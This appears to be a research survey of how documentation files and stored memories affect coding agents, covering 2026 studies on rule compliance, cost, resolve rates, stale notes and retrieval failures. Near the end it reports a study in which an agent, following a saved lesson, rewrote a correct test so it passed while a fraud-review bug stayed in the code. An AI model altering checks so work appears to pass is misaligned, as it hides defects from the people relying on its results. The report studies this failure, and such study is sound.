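The documentation totals about 26,200 lines, roughly a quarter the size of the code. Vasilopoulos began with a main file of about 100 lines and wrote more when an agent kept failing in the same area or he had to explain something twice. This approach, like Anthropic's similar advice, works when the first mistake does little harm.

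Upkeep took one to two hours a week. When a code change affected a document, he had the agent update it in the same session, which added about five minutes. He also reviewed all the documents every two weeks. Even so, outdated documents were the main cause of failure. At least twice they led agents to write code that conflicted with recent changes. In one case, a document on combat still described data fields that he had replaced, and the agent connected the damage calculation to the old ones. The code looked correct, and the error appeared only in testing.

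He wrote a script that warns the agent at the start of a session if code has changed but its document has not. The script suits technical documentation, as does Copilot's check of its stored facts, but neither can detect a change to a contract.

The report also describes two encouraging cases. In 74 sessions over four weeks, agents used the document on saving games, and Vasilopoulos reports no bugs in that part of the system. In the other case, a search for documentation on how the game drops items found nothing, so the agent read about ten source files and wrote the missing document before anyone changed the code.

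This single case shows that one person could maintain documentation on this scale, roughly what that required and how the documentation failed. Nobody built the same game without the documentation, so the case can't show how much it helped, and Vasilopoulos makes no causal claim. The case is even weaker evidence about business context, because the documents he describes cover technical design. He also worked alone, so no rule had to pass from one colleague to another, which is the step that fails in the price table example.

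### Recording the reason with the rule

The wording of a rule affects how many situations it covers. Suppose the team's file contains this line:

"Do not delete the old price table."

An agent that follows this rule will leave the table alone during the clean-up. But if its next task is to move billing to a new service, it could keep the table and still have the new service charge everyone the new prices, which would break the contracts.

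A longer note avoids this:

"Customers on old contracts keep their old prices because the contracts guarantee them. Billing reads those prices from the old price table."

An agent can infer from this note that the new service needs the old prices too, although the note never mentions a new service, and that a script to raise all prices by 5% should skip these customers. Unlike the rule alone, the note also gives the condition under which the rule ends, so a later developer will know it is safe to remove the table once the last of the contracts has expired.

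None of the studies above tests this reasoning about what each note allows an agent to infer. *Evolution Context Gap* (Chondamrongkul, Rueangsirarak and Jakkaew, 2026), which Shanto and colleagues cite, concerns a related omission, the lack of information in documentation files about how the software evolved.

Vasilopoulos describes one episode that fits the argument. In his game, two players' machines have to compute the same result for every shot, but after a change to the game's clocks they sometimes did not. Five attempts to fix this failed. The networking specialist agent, whose instructions explained why the results had to match and what could make them differ, then found three faults and recommended replacing time in the calculation with a count of shots, which fixed the bug. A bare instruction to synchronise the clocks would not have suggested that. But Vasilopoulos had already narrowed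 down the problem, and he did not try the same bug with shorter instructions.

Giving the reason also carries a risk, because an agent may use it to justify an exception. For instance, it may decide that a customer who switched to a larger plan has given up the old price, when that depends on the contract. The note is safer with one more sentence: "Ask the contracts team before changing what any of these customers pay."

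## How documentation files affect agents' work

An agent given a documentation file may follow its instructions, finish tasks faster or more cheaply, and complete more of them correctly, but none of these effects guarantees the others. For example, an agent that follows an instruction to run every test before finishing will take longer, and its code may be no more correct.

Experiments from 2026 found that agents often follow documentation files. The files could increase or reduce time and cost, and they made little measurable difference to how many tasks agents completed. But most of the tasks did not depend on information missing from both the code and the request, such as the price promise.

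### Whether agents follow the file

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026), by Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, mostly at ETH Zurich, compares four agents' work on the same tasks with and without a documentation file. The agents were Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5, Codex with GPT-5.2, Codex with the smaller GPT-5.1 mini, and Qwen Code with Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-Coder. The researchers tallied which tools the agents used to see whether they followed the files.

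Agents used uv, which installs Python packages, 1.6 times per task on average when the file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it did not. For tools specific to one repository, the figures were 2.5 and under 0.05. Part of the gap may exist because a file is more likely to mention uv if the project already uses it. But on the same tasks, agents also used these tools more with a file than without one.

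These counts show that agents respond to what a file mentions, but not how reliably they obey a rule. McMillan (2026) measured this reliability in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, using a rule that a program could check. He gave Claude Code a file that told it to start every function it wrote or changed with the comment "// @tracked", supposedly for an internal code audit. (A function is a block of code that does one job.) The comment appeared in none of the 1,669 functions from sessions without a file.

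Across 1,650 sessions and 16,050 functions, McMillan varied four features of the files:

| Feature | What he compared | Share of functions with the comment |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 25, 100, 250 and 500 lines | 60.0%, 65.2%, 67.7%, 64.0% |
| Position of the rule in a 250-line file | Top, a quarter of the way down, middle, three quarters, bottom | 67.7%, 63.2%, 64.0%, 64.0%, 61.8% |
| Number of files | CLAUDE.md alone; with AGENTS.md; with AGENTS.md and two more files in subfolders | 67.7%, 68.2%, 61.7% |
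| Contradiction | No conflicting instruction; a conflicting one in AGENTS.md | 63.7%, 64.1% |

None of these differences was statistically significant after he corrected for the number of comparisons. For length and contradiction, a further analysis favoured no effect by about 10 to 1 and 19 to 1 respectively. The evidence on position and number of files is weaker, ruling out only effects larger than about six points.

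This experiment therefore doesn't support Anthropic's advice to keep each CLAUDE.md under 200 lines, at least for files of up to 500 lines and a rule this simple. The result on contradictions is more surprising, because Anthropic warns that Claude may follow either of two conflicting instructions. Claude may have treated the audit comment as an exception, since the conflicting instruction was a general ban on ordinary comments inside functions.

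The task made much more difference than the layout of the file. In the two tasks that needed only about one function each, 83% and 84% of functions had the comment, compared with 73%, 71% and 45% in the three longer tasks. The 45% was for reworking an existing sidebar, the only task that mainly involved changing old code.

Compliance also tended to fall as Claude wrote more. On average, the odds that a function had the comment dropped by 5.6% with each additional function in the session. Claude left the comment out at least once in about two thirds of the sessions with a file, and in half of those the first omission came by the fourth function. McMillan noticed this decline while analysing the data and had not set out to test it, and one of the three longer tasks showed no steady decline, so the finding needs to be replicated.

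Most sessions used Sonnet 4.6. With the same file, Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's most capable model, complied in 54.9% of functions, compared with 67.7% for Sonnet. Opus 4.7 complied in 82.0%, but it ran on a newer version of Claude Code with different reasoning settings, so the improvement may not come from the model. A team that changes models can't assume its file will work equally well.

These rates are poor for a rule that has to hold in 20 places. The price promise is different because the agent needs to apply it at one moment and can see why it matters. McMillan uses the comment only as a convenient stand-in for rules in general and does not claim that his percentages apply to other rules.

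### Whether agents work faster or more cheaply

In *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files*, Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that agents worked faster with an AGENTS.md file. They had Codex redo 124 small pull requests from 10 repositories, once with the repository's own AGENTS.md and once without it. The original pull requests changed at most 100 lines across no more than five files.

With the file, the median time per task fell by 28.6%, from 98.6 to 70.3 seconds. The median number of output tokens, those the model generates, fell by 16.6%, from 2,925 to 2,440. Both differences were statistically significant. The median for all tokens, including those the model reads, rose slightly, by 1.3%. The clearest gain was therefore in waiting time, and a typical task may not have become cheaper.

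Lulla and colleagues suggest that the files saved the agent from exploring the repository to learn how it was organised. They had not yet analysed the agent's steps to check this. They also did not test whether the code was correct, although they inspected 50 tasks by hand to make sure the agent had made a real attempt.

Gloaguen and colleagues, by contrast, found that documentation files raised costs. Files that the agents generated themselves, with commands such as /init, raised the average cost per task by 20% on one set of tasks and 23% on another. Files written by developers raised it by about 19%. The paper calls the 19% a maximum, but its cost table shows that it is the average over the four agents. For Codex with GPT-5.2, the cost per task rose from $0.38 to $0.54, or about 42%.

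Agents cost more to run with a documentation file because they ran more tests, searched more and read more files. Nearly all the files generated by three of the four models contained an overview of the codebase, as did 8 of the 12 developer-written ones. These overviews did not help agents reach the relevant code in fewer steps. GPT-5.1 mini took longer because it searched for the documentation file and reread it, sometimes more than once, although the harness had already loaded it.

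Osmani (2026), in *Stop Using /init for AGENTS.md*, attributes the disagreement to who wrote the files. He argues that Lulla and colleagues saw savings because developers had documented knowledge that an agent could not easily discover, while generated files repeat what is already in the repository. Repetition probably does waste money, but Osmani's explanation must be incomplete, because developer-written files also raised costs in the ETH study.

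The studies disagree partly because they measured different things. Running time and output tokens can fall while the total cost rises. But this doesn't fully explain the disagreement. GPT-5.2 used 20% more reasoning tokens (text that a model generates to work through a problem) with a developer-written file, whereas Lulla and colleagues found that a closely related model generated less text overall.

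A more promising explanation is that the instructions change what the agent does. In *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, Khatri (2026) tested Claude Code on repositories including opshin, a compiler whose AGENTS.md warns that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. Without the file, Claude Code ran the whole suite an average of 3.67 times per session. It did so 2.44 times with the file in its prompt and 1.67 times with a copy it could look up when needed. The average session fell from 2,689 seconds to 2,066 and 2,032 respectively, a drop of about 24%.

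One sentence could plausibly save time this way, but the evidence is thin. Khatri had only five opshin tasks, four of which went faster with the file, and he found the pattern after the experiment. Codex showed no such saving. On a repository with fast tests, Claude took 82 seconds longer with the file.

Gloaguen and colleagues found that instructions can also raise costs. When they removed the testing instructions from generated files, GPT-5.2's cost per task fell by 21% on one set of tasks and 16% on the other, with no significant change in how many it solved. Since some instructions, such as a warning about slow tests, can save time and others can add cost, there is no reason to expect one figure for what documentation files save.

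### Whether agents complete more tasks

To measure success, Gloaguen and colleagues used two sets of tasks. The first was SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of SWE-bench with 300 tasks from popular Python projects. Since these projects had no documentation files for agents, each agent generated its own. The researchers built the second set, CTXBENCH, from 138 pull requests in 12 lesser-known Python repositories whose developers had written such files. On CTXBENCH, each agent attempted every task without a file, with a generated file and with the developers' file. These were the resolve rates:

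| Agent | No file | Generated file | Developers' file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | 73.2% | 65.2% | 70.3% |
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | 65.2% | 68.1% | 68.1% |
| Codex, GPT-5.1 mini | 54.3% | 50.7% | 55.8% |
| Qwen Code, Qwen3-30B-Coder | 45.7% | 47.1% | 53.6% |
| Average | 59.6% | 57.8% | 62.0% |

The developers' files raised the average resolve rate by 2.4 points (p = 0.21). If the files had no effect, a difference at least this large would turn up by chance about one time in five. Generated files lowered the rate by about 2 points on CTXBENCH (p = 0.37) and 0.5 points on SWE-bench Lite (p = 0.87). None of these differences is good evidence of an effect.

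Most of the 2.4 points came from Qwen, the weakest of the four models. The other three gained half a point on average. But each agent attempted each task only once, and each rate in the table has a standard error of about four points, so a modest benefit could easily have gone unnoticed.

Agents' success rate was about 4 percentage points higher with the developers' files than with generated ones (p = 0.038). This was the only statistically significant difference in success rate. The paper's introduction gives the gap as 7%, which is the relative difference.

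Many summaries of the study quote figures from its first version, from February 2026, which differ from those in the revised version. Osmani, for example, writes that generated files reduced success by 2 to 3% and that developer-written files improved it by about 4%. McMillan cites the study as finding that documentation files tend to reduce success. In the revised version, average success is still lower with generated files and higher with developer-written ones, but the differences are smaller, and the researchers no longer claim that generated files do harm. In their abstract for a workshop at the ICLR machine-learning conference, Gloaguen and colleagues report "no improvement" in success.

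Khatri also found no effect on success, with newer models. He used 17 tasks from three Python repositories and two agents: Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, which attempted 15 of the tasks, and Codex with GPT-5.5. Each agent attempted each of its tasks three times under each of three conditions: with no documentation, with the full AGENTS.md in the prompt, and with topic files it could look up in the repository. This gave 288 runs that he could score.

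Claude Code passed 53.3% of runs without documentation and 55.6% with either the full file or topic files. Codex passed 58.8% without documentation, 56.9% with the full file and 52.9% with topic files. Neither agent did better with topic files than with the full file, although for two of the repositories the topic files contained roughly 10 and 18 times as much text as AGENTS.md. The topic-file condition therefore changed the amount of material as well as how it was delivered.

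The experiment was too small to detect anything but a very large effect. Khatri's simulations show that an experiment of this size would detect a 30-point increase in the pass rate from documentation only 57% of the time. Detecting a 10-point effect reliably would take 120 to 200 tasks. On most of his tasks, the agent either passed every time or failed every time, so they were of little use for the comparison. He estimates that the true effect is below 10 points for Claude Code and 15 for Codex, but notes that the experiment lacked the power to establish this.

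His analysis of failures is more informative. He examined four tasks in which an agent failed only a few tests, since these were the ones that a single extra fact would be most likely to rescue:

- In one opshin task, the agent built the required optimisation but introduced a bug.
- In another, it knew a rule from the code but connected the check wrongly.
- A third opshin task needed difficult reasoning about types, the categories of data that a program handles.
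- In a task on Google's Firebase library, the agent had to refresh login tokens before they expired. It wrote code that tried again after a request failed.

Khatri concludes that the agents lacked skill, not knowledge. This seems right for the first three cases but is less clear for the Firebase case. Refreshing in advance and retrying after a failure are both reasonable designs, and the agent could have learned which one the maintainers wanted from a line such as "Refresh login tokens before they expire". If the task description did not make their preference clear, the agent lacked knowledge that the repository's general guide did not supply either.

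He then ran 36 more sessions on the Firebase task and one of the opshin tasks to see whether the real AGENTS.md would turn a failure into a pass. It never did for either agent. On the Firebase task, Claude Code passed two of three attempts without documentation, one with the full file, and none with the topic files, but those numbers are too small to show that the documentation hurt performance.

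Khatri also offers an explanation for the apparent conflict between the two earlier studies. A task can reveal an effect only if the agent sometimes passes and sometimes fails, and he found that these borderline tasks differ between agents. Of the 15 tasks both his agents attempted, six were borderline for only one agent. Lulla and colleagues used Codex, while Gloaguen and colleagues used agents that Khatri describes as Claude-family, so he suggests that the two studies may have picked tasks that were borderline for different agents.

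The point about borderline tasks is useful for designing experiments, but the explanation does not fit these two studies. Gloaguen and colleagues ran four agents from three model families, including two Codex agents with OpenAI models. Lulla and colleagues did not measure correctness, so the two studies disagree about efficiency, not success. Lulla and colleagues measured shorter runs and less output, which Khatri attributes to the mechanics of adding text to the prompt. But a longer prompt should add tokens and time.

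In the data on individual runs, too, following a file does not necessarily help an agent succeed. After accounting for the task, McMillan found no detectable link between how often Claude followed the comment rule in a session and how many tests it passed. This is unsurprising, since comments do not change what a program does. Following a rule can also do harm. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) found that Codex's pass rate on hidden tests fell from 99.0% to 67.7% when it followed an ambiguous rule in the file, while the pass rates of three other agents with the same file changed by less than 2.5 percentage points.

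### Facts missing from both the code and the prompt

The ETH result applies to tasks that an agent can complete without private knowledge, because Gloaguen and colleagues designed CTXBENCH that way. Many of the pull requests came from small projects with poor descriptions, some of them empty.

The researchers therefore had another agent rewrite each task description. The agent saw the pull request, any linked issues and the code of the real solution. Descriptions of new features had to specify the inputs, outputs, side effects, error handling and exact wording of any messages. The researchers then read all the descriptions to check that they were complete and did not give away the solution. They also reviewed the tests and edited them for 25 of the 138 tasks, because those tests required details that the description did not specify.

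OpenAI removed underspecified tasks from SWE-bench for similar reasons. But the rewritten prompts already contained what a file of business context would add. The finding that documentation files made little difference therefore applies to general guidance, such as the overviews, build commands and testing instructions that fill most of these files, and not to facts missing from both the code and the prompt.

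Another part of the study suggests that missing facts matter a great deal. The researchers also rewrote the descriptions of SWE-bench tasks in the same way and ran two agents on them without documentation files. GPT-5.2's resolve rate rose from 57.0% to 70.8%, and Qwen's from 30.3% to 46.9%. These gains of about 14 and 17 points are far larger than the average effect of any documentation file in the study. Some of the improvement may come from hints, since the agent that wrote the new descriptions had seen the solutions, but much of it probably came from telling the agents what the requester wanted.

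With the original, less complete descriptions, a generated file still did not help much. GPT-5.2 lost about 2 points and Qwen gained about 2. The agent wrote the file from the repository, so the file could not contain decisions developers had made elsewhere. None of the comparisons paired an incomplete description with a file that supplied the missing information, so these results do not show that agents fail to use such information when they have it.

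Suppose CTXBENCH included the task of cleaning up the old price table. If the tests checked what old customers pay, the rewritten description would have to mention their contracts, and the agent could pass without reading the documentation file. If neither the tests nor the description covered the contracts, an agent that deleted the table would still pass. In both cases, a line about the price promise in CLAUDE.md would not affect the resolve rate, even though it could prevent wrong invoices at a real company.

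The researchers did test one case where the file was the only source of some information. They removed the other documentation, including READMEs and example code, from the repositories and reran three of the agents. Generated files then raised the resolve rate by 2.7 points on average. The effect is small, probably because the agents could still read the code, but it fits the researchers' view that generated files usually repeat what the agent can find elsewhere.

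The ETH study recommends leaving out generated files for now and limiting human-written ones to necessary instructions that the README does not already give. Osmani proposes a similar test, which is to delete any line that tells the agent something it could learn from the code. The price promise passes both tests, so the ETH study gives no reason to leave it out, although it does give good reason to delete an overview of the folders.

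*Precedent or Intent?* by Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) provides the best evidence among these experiments that a line in a file can change the outcome. The researchers asked agents to add a feature to an existing program in which one detail could be handled in two ways, such as returning a task's ID as a number or as text. Both versions passed the same tests. The researchers scored the agent's choice separately from whether its code worked, and counted a trial as a joint success only if the code worked and the agent made the choice they wanted.

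Existing code strongly influenced the agents. In one part of the study, all the existing code did the opposite of what the agents did without examples, and the task description asked them to follow the project's conventions. The agents copied the existing code in 359 of 360 trials. A written rule could reverse this. In four open-source projects, agents achieved joint success in 0 of 120 trials without a rule and 117 of 120 with one in the documentation file. The resolve rate alone would not have shown this change, because code that broke the rule also passed the tests.

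That is far better than the 60 to 68% McMillan found for his comment. One likely reason is that each of these trials required a single decision, while McMillan's longer tasks required adding the same comment to about 16 functions. The rule also concerned how the program behaves, so an agent had less reason to treat it as a formality.

The price promise resembles these rules in that the existing code suggests the wrong choice. But the promise would be harder to apply, because the rules in the controlled part of the study named the exact choice and stated that it took priority over existing code. An agent that reads "Customers on old contracts keep their old prices" has to work out for itself that this affects a request to clean up a table, and then give the promise more weight than the request.

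Khatri leaves open whether a file helps when it contains a fact the agent cannot infer. A researcher could test this directly with the price example by leaving the promise out of both the code and the request, putting it in the documentation file for half the runs, and comparing what the old customers pay afterwards.

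## Whether stored memories help later work

Muku (2026) ran a small experiment of this kind in *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents*, but put the missing fact in a stored memory instead of a documentation file. The test repository contained two login modules that exported the same function and looked equally suitable. The team had approved only one, and nothing in the code showed which. One session recorded the decision, and an agent in a later session had to choose which module to import.

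NP-Bench mainly tests whether several agents can work on the same code without breaking each other's changes, but one of its experiments tests whether a stored memory keeps agents from repeating a mistake. With the memory, the rate at which agents repeated the mistake of choosing an unapproved module fell from 100% to 0%, both for Claude Opus 4.8, a frontier model, and for the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, with five runs each.

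### What the login experiment isolates

The experiment separates missing information from lack of skill. Agents could not infer the team's choice from the code, so the stronger model had no advantage. Agents without the memory called the two modules "a genuine tie" and guessed, while those with it cited the team's policy.

*Magnolia* (2026) found the same pattern in computational chemistry. On one task with 13 items, agents got at most one right without their memory and at least 12 with it. They also succeeded when the researchers gave them the decisive facts directly, so they had failed because they lacked those facts, not because they were unable to do the task.

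The size of the effect in the login experiment is less certain. If agents had guessed evenly between the two modules, the chance of ten wrong guesses in a row would have been about one in 1,000, so the models probably shared some preference, perhaps for a name or for the module they saw first, and the approved module happened to be the other one. If the team had approved the module that agents preferred, the agents would have made few mistakes without the memory, and the memory would have seemed almost useless.

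Five runs are also too few to rule out a high mistake rate. By Muku's method for confidence intervals, no mistakes in five runs is compatible with a true rate as high as 43%. Muku describes results from so few runs as pilots.

The login experiment's scoring is a strength because it checks which module the agent's import line names. Muku retracted an earlier result, an apparent improvement from 70% to 100% in following recorded decisions, because its scoring program had marked correct replies as wrong.

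This is still a favourable case for memory, because the recorded decision was clear and current and directly answered the question the agent faced. A note about contracts, by contrast, does not directly tell an agent how to handle a request to clean up a table.

An agent with someone to ask could have avoided the mistake without any memory. The agents had already recognised that they couldn't determine the right choice from the code, and asking "Which login module does the team use?" would have been enough. Muku reports no option to ask, so its experiment compares remembering with guessing and can't show whether remembering is better than asking.

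### Why recall and use need separate tests

An agent can store a fact, retrieve it and repeat it correctly without doing better work. For example, it may correctly tell a developer what customers on old contracts pay, then delete the old price table in its next task because the developer didn't mention contracts in that request. Testing only whether the agent can answer the pricing question would not reveal this mistake.

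Many tests of agents' memory only check whether the system can answer questions about a long history of conversations. *MOMENTO* (Merin, Anugraha and colleagues, 2026) argues that this does not show whether a memory leads to better decisions. Such tests can also give too high a score to a system that never discards anything. In *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026), a study of personalised assistants, every system's scores fell sharply once the researchers penalised obsolete memories.

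Recall is a good guide to success when the work is answering questions. In *What Should an Agent Remember?* (2026), a small model answered 74.7% of questions correctly when it had the necessary fact and none when it had no memory. With a limited memory that retrieved the right fact for 47.3% of questions, it answered 36.3% correctly. This is close to the 35% expected if it answered 74.7% of those questions correctly and no others.

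Programming tasks have no such simple relationship, because an agent can often work out what it needs from the code, or have the right fact and fail for another reason. *Delivered, Not Used* (2026) examined what coding agents did with the memories they received. Among 383 attempts in which an agent put a memory to good use, 89 (23.2%) still failed. Of the 383, 260 were on tasks that the agent had also solved in all four of its runs without memory, so it would probably have solved those tasks anyway.

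### Early benchmarks

Two benchmarks from 2025 tried to measure whether models use earlier information in their work, rather than whether they can recall it. *From Tools to Teammates* (Rakotonirina, Hamdy and colleagues, 2025) introduced MemoryCode, a set of 360 simulated histories in which a mentor trains a new employee over 1 to 100 sessions. Among unrelated talk about office life, the mentor gives simple coding rules, such as starting every function name with "g_", and may later change the prefix to "h_". The model must then write a function that follows the latest version of each rule, although the request does not mention the rules.

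GPT-4o followed a rule about 90% of the time when given that rule alone. With histories of more than 15 sessions, its score fell to 0.30, and at 100 sessions every model scored around 0.1. Scores also fell with each additional change to a rule.

Finding the rules in the text was only part of the difficulty. When the researchers gave one model, Command R+, just the sequence of rules and changes, without the surrounding conversation, it did only slightly better. They concluded that the models mostly failed to work out which rules now applied.

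MemoryCode gave the model the whole history each time, so it did not test a memory store. It also used old models, and newer ones seem much better at finding a fact in a long text, at least when the task plainly calls for it. In Muku's tests, both Claude models could find the current format of a payment record among four similar but wrong ones in 100,000 tokens of code, and Opus 4.8 could do so in about 280,000. The longest history in MemoryCode had 63,000 tokens.

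Coding agents may not have improved as much at applying a rule without a reminder. In McMillan's 2026 experiment on documentation files, Claude Code added a required comment to only about two thirds of functions, even though the rule never changed and was in its context from the start.

In *SWE-Bench-CL*, Joshi, Chowdhury and Uysal (2025) arranged 273 tasks from SWE-bench Verified into eight sequences, one per repository, ordered by date and difficulty so that an agent could learn from earlier tasks. Their first comparison of models with and without memory was inconclusive because the models mostly solved fewer than 8.5% of tasks in either case and the testing software often broke down. Since most attempts failed, the memory also probably consisted mostly of failed attempts. They proposed a full evaluation but had not completed it.

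The fixes for different tasks had little in common, with an average similarity of 0.18 on a scale where 1 means identical wording. This helps explain later results, because experience from one bug may be of little use on the next, even in the same repository.

### The same tasks with and without memory

*VibeMemBench* (2026) is a much better test of whether experience helps with programming. It contains 111 tasks from 90 repositories, including bug fixes, new features and configuration changes, along with 3,634 records of earlier work in those repositories. The researchers ran each task with and without memory, keeping the model, tools and budget the same, and used hidden tests to check whether the agent had succeeded.

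The researchers chose tasks where memory could help. They had an agent complete earlier tasks in the same repository, then had a model condense the record of each one into a short lesson with four parts: the type of bug, its cause, the pattern of the fix and what to reuse. They kept a task only if such lessons raised the success rate of a reference model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, in four trial runs. Because there were so few runs, some tasks probably qualified by luck.

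They then gave the same lessons to five other models, with four runs per task:

| Model | Resolve rate without memory | With the selected lesson | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 67.1% | 67.1% | 0.0 (−5.6 to +5.9) |
| GLM-5 | 55.0% | 57.4% | +2.4 (−2.3 to +7.2) |
| GLM-5.2 | 76.8% | 80.4% | +3.6 (−0.9 to +8.1) |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 69.8% | 74.3% | +4.5 (−0.2 to +9.5) |
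| Qwen3.8-Max | 79.1% | 80.2% | +1.1 (−2.9 to +5.4) |

Four of the five models did better with memory, by 1.1 to 4.5 points, but every interval includes zero. This is weak evidence of a small benefit, and the tasks were chosen because memory had already helped another model on them.

All five models also took fewer steps with the lessons, but three of them also took fewer steps when the researchers inserted a passage of everyday sentences unrelated to software. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the irrelevant passage reduced the number of steps more than the lesson did (3.2 against 2.7). All three models solved slightly fewer tasks with the irrelevant passage than with no memory.

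In practice nobody selects the right lesson in advance. The researchers therefore gave the full history to four existing memory systems, which had to extract useful information, store it and choose one record for each task. These are the changes in resolve rate, in points, compared with no memory:

| Memory system | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GLM-5 | Kimi K2.7 Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | −4.3 | −5.5 | −1.8 |
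| SimpleMem | −0.2 | −1.8 | −0.2 |
| MemoryOS | −2.5 | +2.0 | −3.8 |
| A-MEM | −4.0 | −2.5 | −4.0 |

Eleven of the 12 pairings of an agent with a memory system did no better than the agent without memory. Overall, agents with a memory system passed 127 fewer of 5,328 runs than agents without one, a drop of about 2.4 percentage points. Giving DeepSeek-V4-Pro up to five Mem0 records instead of one did not close the gap.

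These results are better evidence that the systems did not help than that they did harm. Only one interval, for Mem0 with GLM-5, lies entirely below zero, and one such result in 12 comparisons could easily occur by chance. The comparisons are also not independent, because each model's four results share a single set of runs without memory. If those runs happened to go well, all four systems would look worse.

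### What went wrong with the retrieved records

The researchers traced 231 cases in which DeepSeek-V4-Pro or Kimi did worse with a memory system than without one. They compared each retrieved record with the lesson known to be useful and identified the first step that failed:

- In 16.0% of cases, the useful history had never entered the store.
- In 1.3%, the system had stored it but retrieved something unrelated.
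- In 69.3%, the system found relevant history but had dropped the fix or buried it in a long transcript.
- In 13.4%, the record was good and the agent still failed.

The memory systems usually found roughly the right history but presented it badly. On one task in aiohttp, a Python library for web requests, DeepSeek-V4-Pro passed all four runs without memory. The selected lesson for that task was five lines long, but A-MEM supplied 334 lines about a different bug. With A-MEM, the model worked on the wrong file and failed all four runs.

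The records' length seems to have been a large part of the problem. Many of the bad records contained instructions left over from earlier tasks, which might have misled the agent. Removing those lines recovered an average of 0.60 passes per case, but removing the same number of other lines at random recovered 0.48. Cases selected because they went badly are likely to improve somewhat when rerun, even with no changes, so both figures may overstate the benefit of shorter records.

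The breakdown is also approximate. When two other models relabelled the cases, they often disagreed about whether a record was irrelevant or just badly written. They agreed that most failures came from the records rather than from how the agents used them. The two categories together accounted for 62% to 81% of failures, depending on the rater.

*VibeMemBench* offers a second explanation, that memory helps a model on tasks it would otherwise struggle with and hurts it on tasks it would pass anyway. In 42% of the combinations of task, model and memory system, the model had passed all four runs without memory, so a record could worsen the result but not improve it. When the same record helped one model and hurt another, the model it helped was nearly always the one that had done worse without memory.

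Chance alone would produce much of this pattern. A model that passes a task four times out of four has probably been a little lucky and will tend to do worse next time, whatever text it receives. *Delivered, Not Used* compares repeated runs without memory, and in any two of them, each run passed about 18 tasks that the other failed. Adding memory made about the same difference, with 17 to 20 tasks gained and 15 to 21 lost. Of the 87 failures with memory on tasks that all four runs without it had passed, only one involved a harmful use of a memory.

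Some evidence suggests that stored experience can make strong models perform worse. *REM* (2026) tested a store of past experience with five models. The three weakest gained 1.0 to 4.1 points from a document drawn from the store, while the two strongest scored lower under every memory condition than without memory, and Opus 4.8 fell from 47.5% to 39.4%. The researchers suggest that the document displaced reasoning that would have found the bug unaided. But most of these figures come from a single run, and in *VibeMemBench* a model's overall strength did not predict whether memory helped it.

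Opus 4.8 was tested in both *REM* and the login experiment, with opposite results, most likely because the two involved different kinds of facts. A lesson from an old bug mostly repeats what a strong model can find in the code, much like the overviews in documentation files that made no measurable difference to success. In the login experiment, the relevant fact was the team's choice of login module, which was not in the code.

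*VibeMemBench* therefore provides little evidence about business facts. Its memory systems chose a record from the task description before the agent had looked at any code, whereas some products, such as Claude, can open a stored note partway through a task. In the price table example, the best time to search the notes would be when the agent finds accounts that still use the old prices. The benchmark also didn't include any Claude or GPT models.

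*One Run Is Not Enough* (2026) tested giving an agent reminders during a task and found no measurable difference. However, the agent used a small Gemma 4 model, and the reminders repeated its own last finding rather than supplying a fact it never had.

### Outdated notes

Stored notes can become outdated before an agent reads them. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) tested how this affects Claude Code and Codex, using documentation files in 40 projects. In one case, the file told agents to report events with Python's print command, but every existing module had moved to a logging library. The agents followed the outdated file in most choices. Claude Code typically mentioned the conflict in its final message, after it had written the new code the old way.

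The researchers added one sentence to the user's instructions saying that existing code takes precedence when it disagrees with documentation. Agents then followed the code in nine out of ten choices.

This remedy is good for technical conventions but dangerous for business rules. In the price table example, the code is misleading and the note is right, so an agent that always trusted the code would move the remaining accounts to the new prices. A safer instruction would tell the agent to put the code ahead of the notes only on matters that can be checked in the code, such as file locations and naming, though the study did not test this.

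An outdated note does no harm if the agent has no reason to use it. In *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026), one instruction file gave an old location for a set of files. When a bug report was vague but pointed towards those files, Claude Haiku went to the old location in all 20 runs and Claude Sonnet in 19. When the report named the faulty function, Haiku went there in 4 runs and Sonnet in 12. Agents that found the right file within their first two steps never went to the old location. An outdated note about prices would probably also be most dangerous when the request is vague and the agent relies on the note to decide what to do.

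Records of past sessions can also mislead an agent that treats them as current. Merin and colleagues tested customer service agents on 161 tasks that depended on earlier conversations. The most common failure was leaving out a tool call, usually a check such as looking up a customer's current membership benefits. The researchers think the agents assumed that nothing had changed, but this is an inference, since agents may also skip checks when they have no history. A coding agent could make a similar mistake if it read a note from March about a customer's old contract and assumed in November that the contract was still in force.

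### Notes applied in the wrong place

An accurate lesson can also do harm when applied to a situation it doesn't fit. In *The Memory Trap* (2026), an agent spent ten sessions correctly repairing tests that were outdated by changes to a third-party library. The agent then saved a note that this was a recurring pattern and that the test needed updating whenever the library code changed.

The researchers next gave an agent a similar-looking case in which the test was right and the code was wrong. The program should have flagged a payment for review if any fraud signal was present, but it did so only if all of them were. The agent could not edit the faulty file. Without a note of this kind, it left the test alone and reported the bug in all 12 runs. With one, it rewrote the test in all 12 runs. The test then passed, but payments with only one fraud signal still went through without review.

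The researchers built this case to expose the problem, so the 12 out of 12 result doesn't show how often it happens in ordinary work. The case does show how a reasonable habit can become a rule without limits once an agent saves it as a note. For example, if a team's first three price clean-ups involved no old contracts, an agent might save the lesson that leftover prices are safe to migrate.

### Stored claims that override evidence

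The most troubling figures come from general question-answering assistants, not coding agents. Liu and Ding (2026), in *What to Admit and How to Present*, tested ways to control which memories reach the model. One inserts every retrieved memory word for word, and another filters memories by relevance to the question. In Liu and Ding's own two designs, a model assesses each memory, for example as a verified fact or merely the user's belief, and fixed rules then determine whether it is included. One design assesses whole notes, and the other splits them into parts.

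They ran four kinds of task, with 300 questions each. The figures are failure rates:

| Type of failure | All memories inserted | Relevance filter | Whole notes assessed | Parts of notes assessed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A stored preference distorts a factual answer | 45.2% | 45.5% | 23.7% | 20.4% |
| The assistant applies a preference outside its scope | 33.3% | 22.7% | 27.0% | 25.3% |
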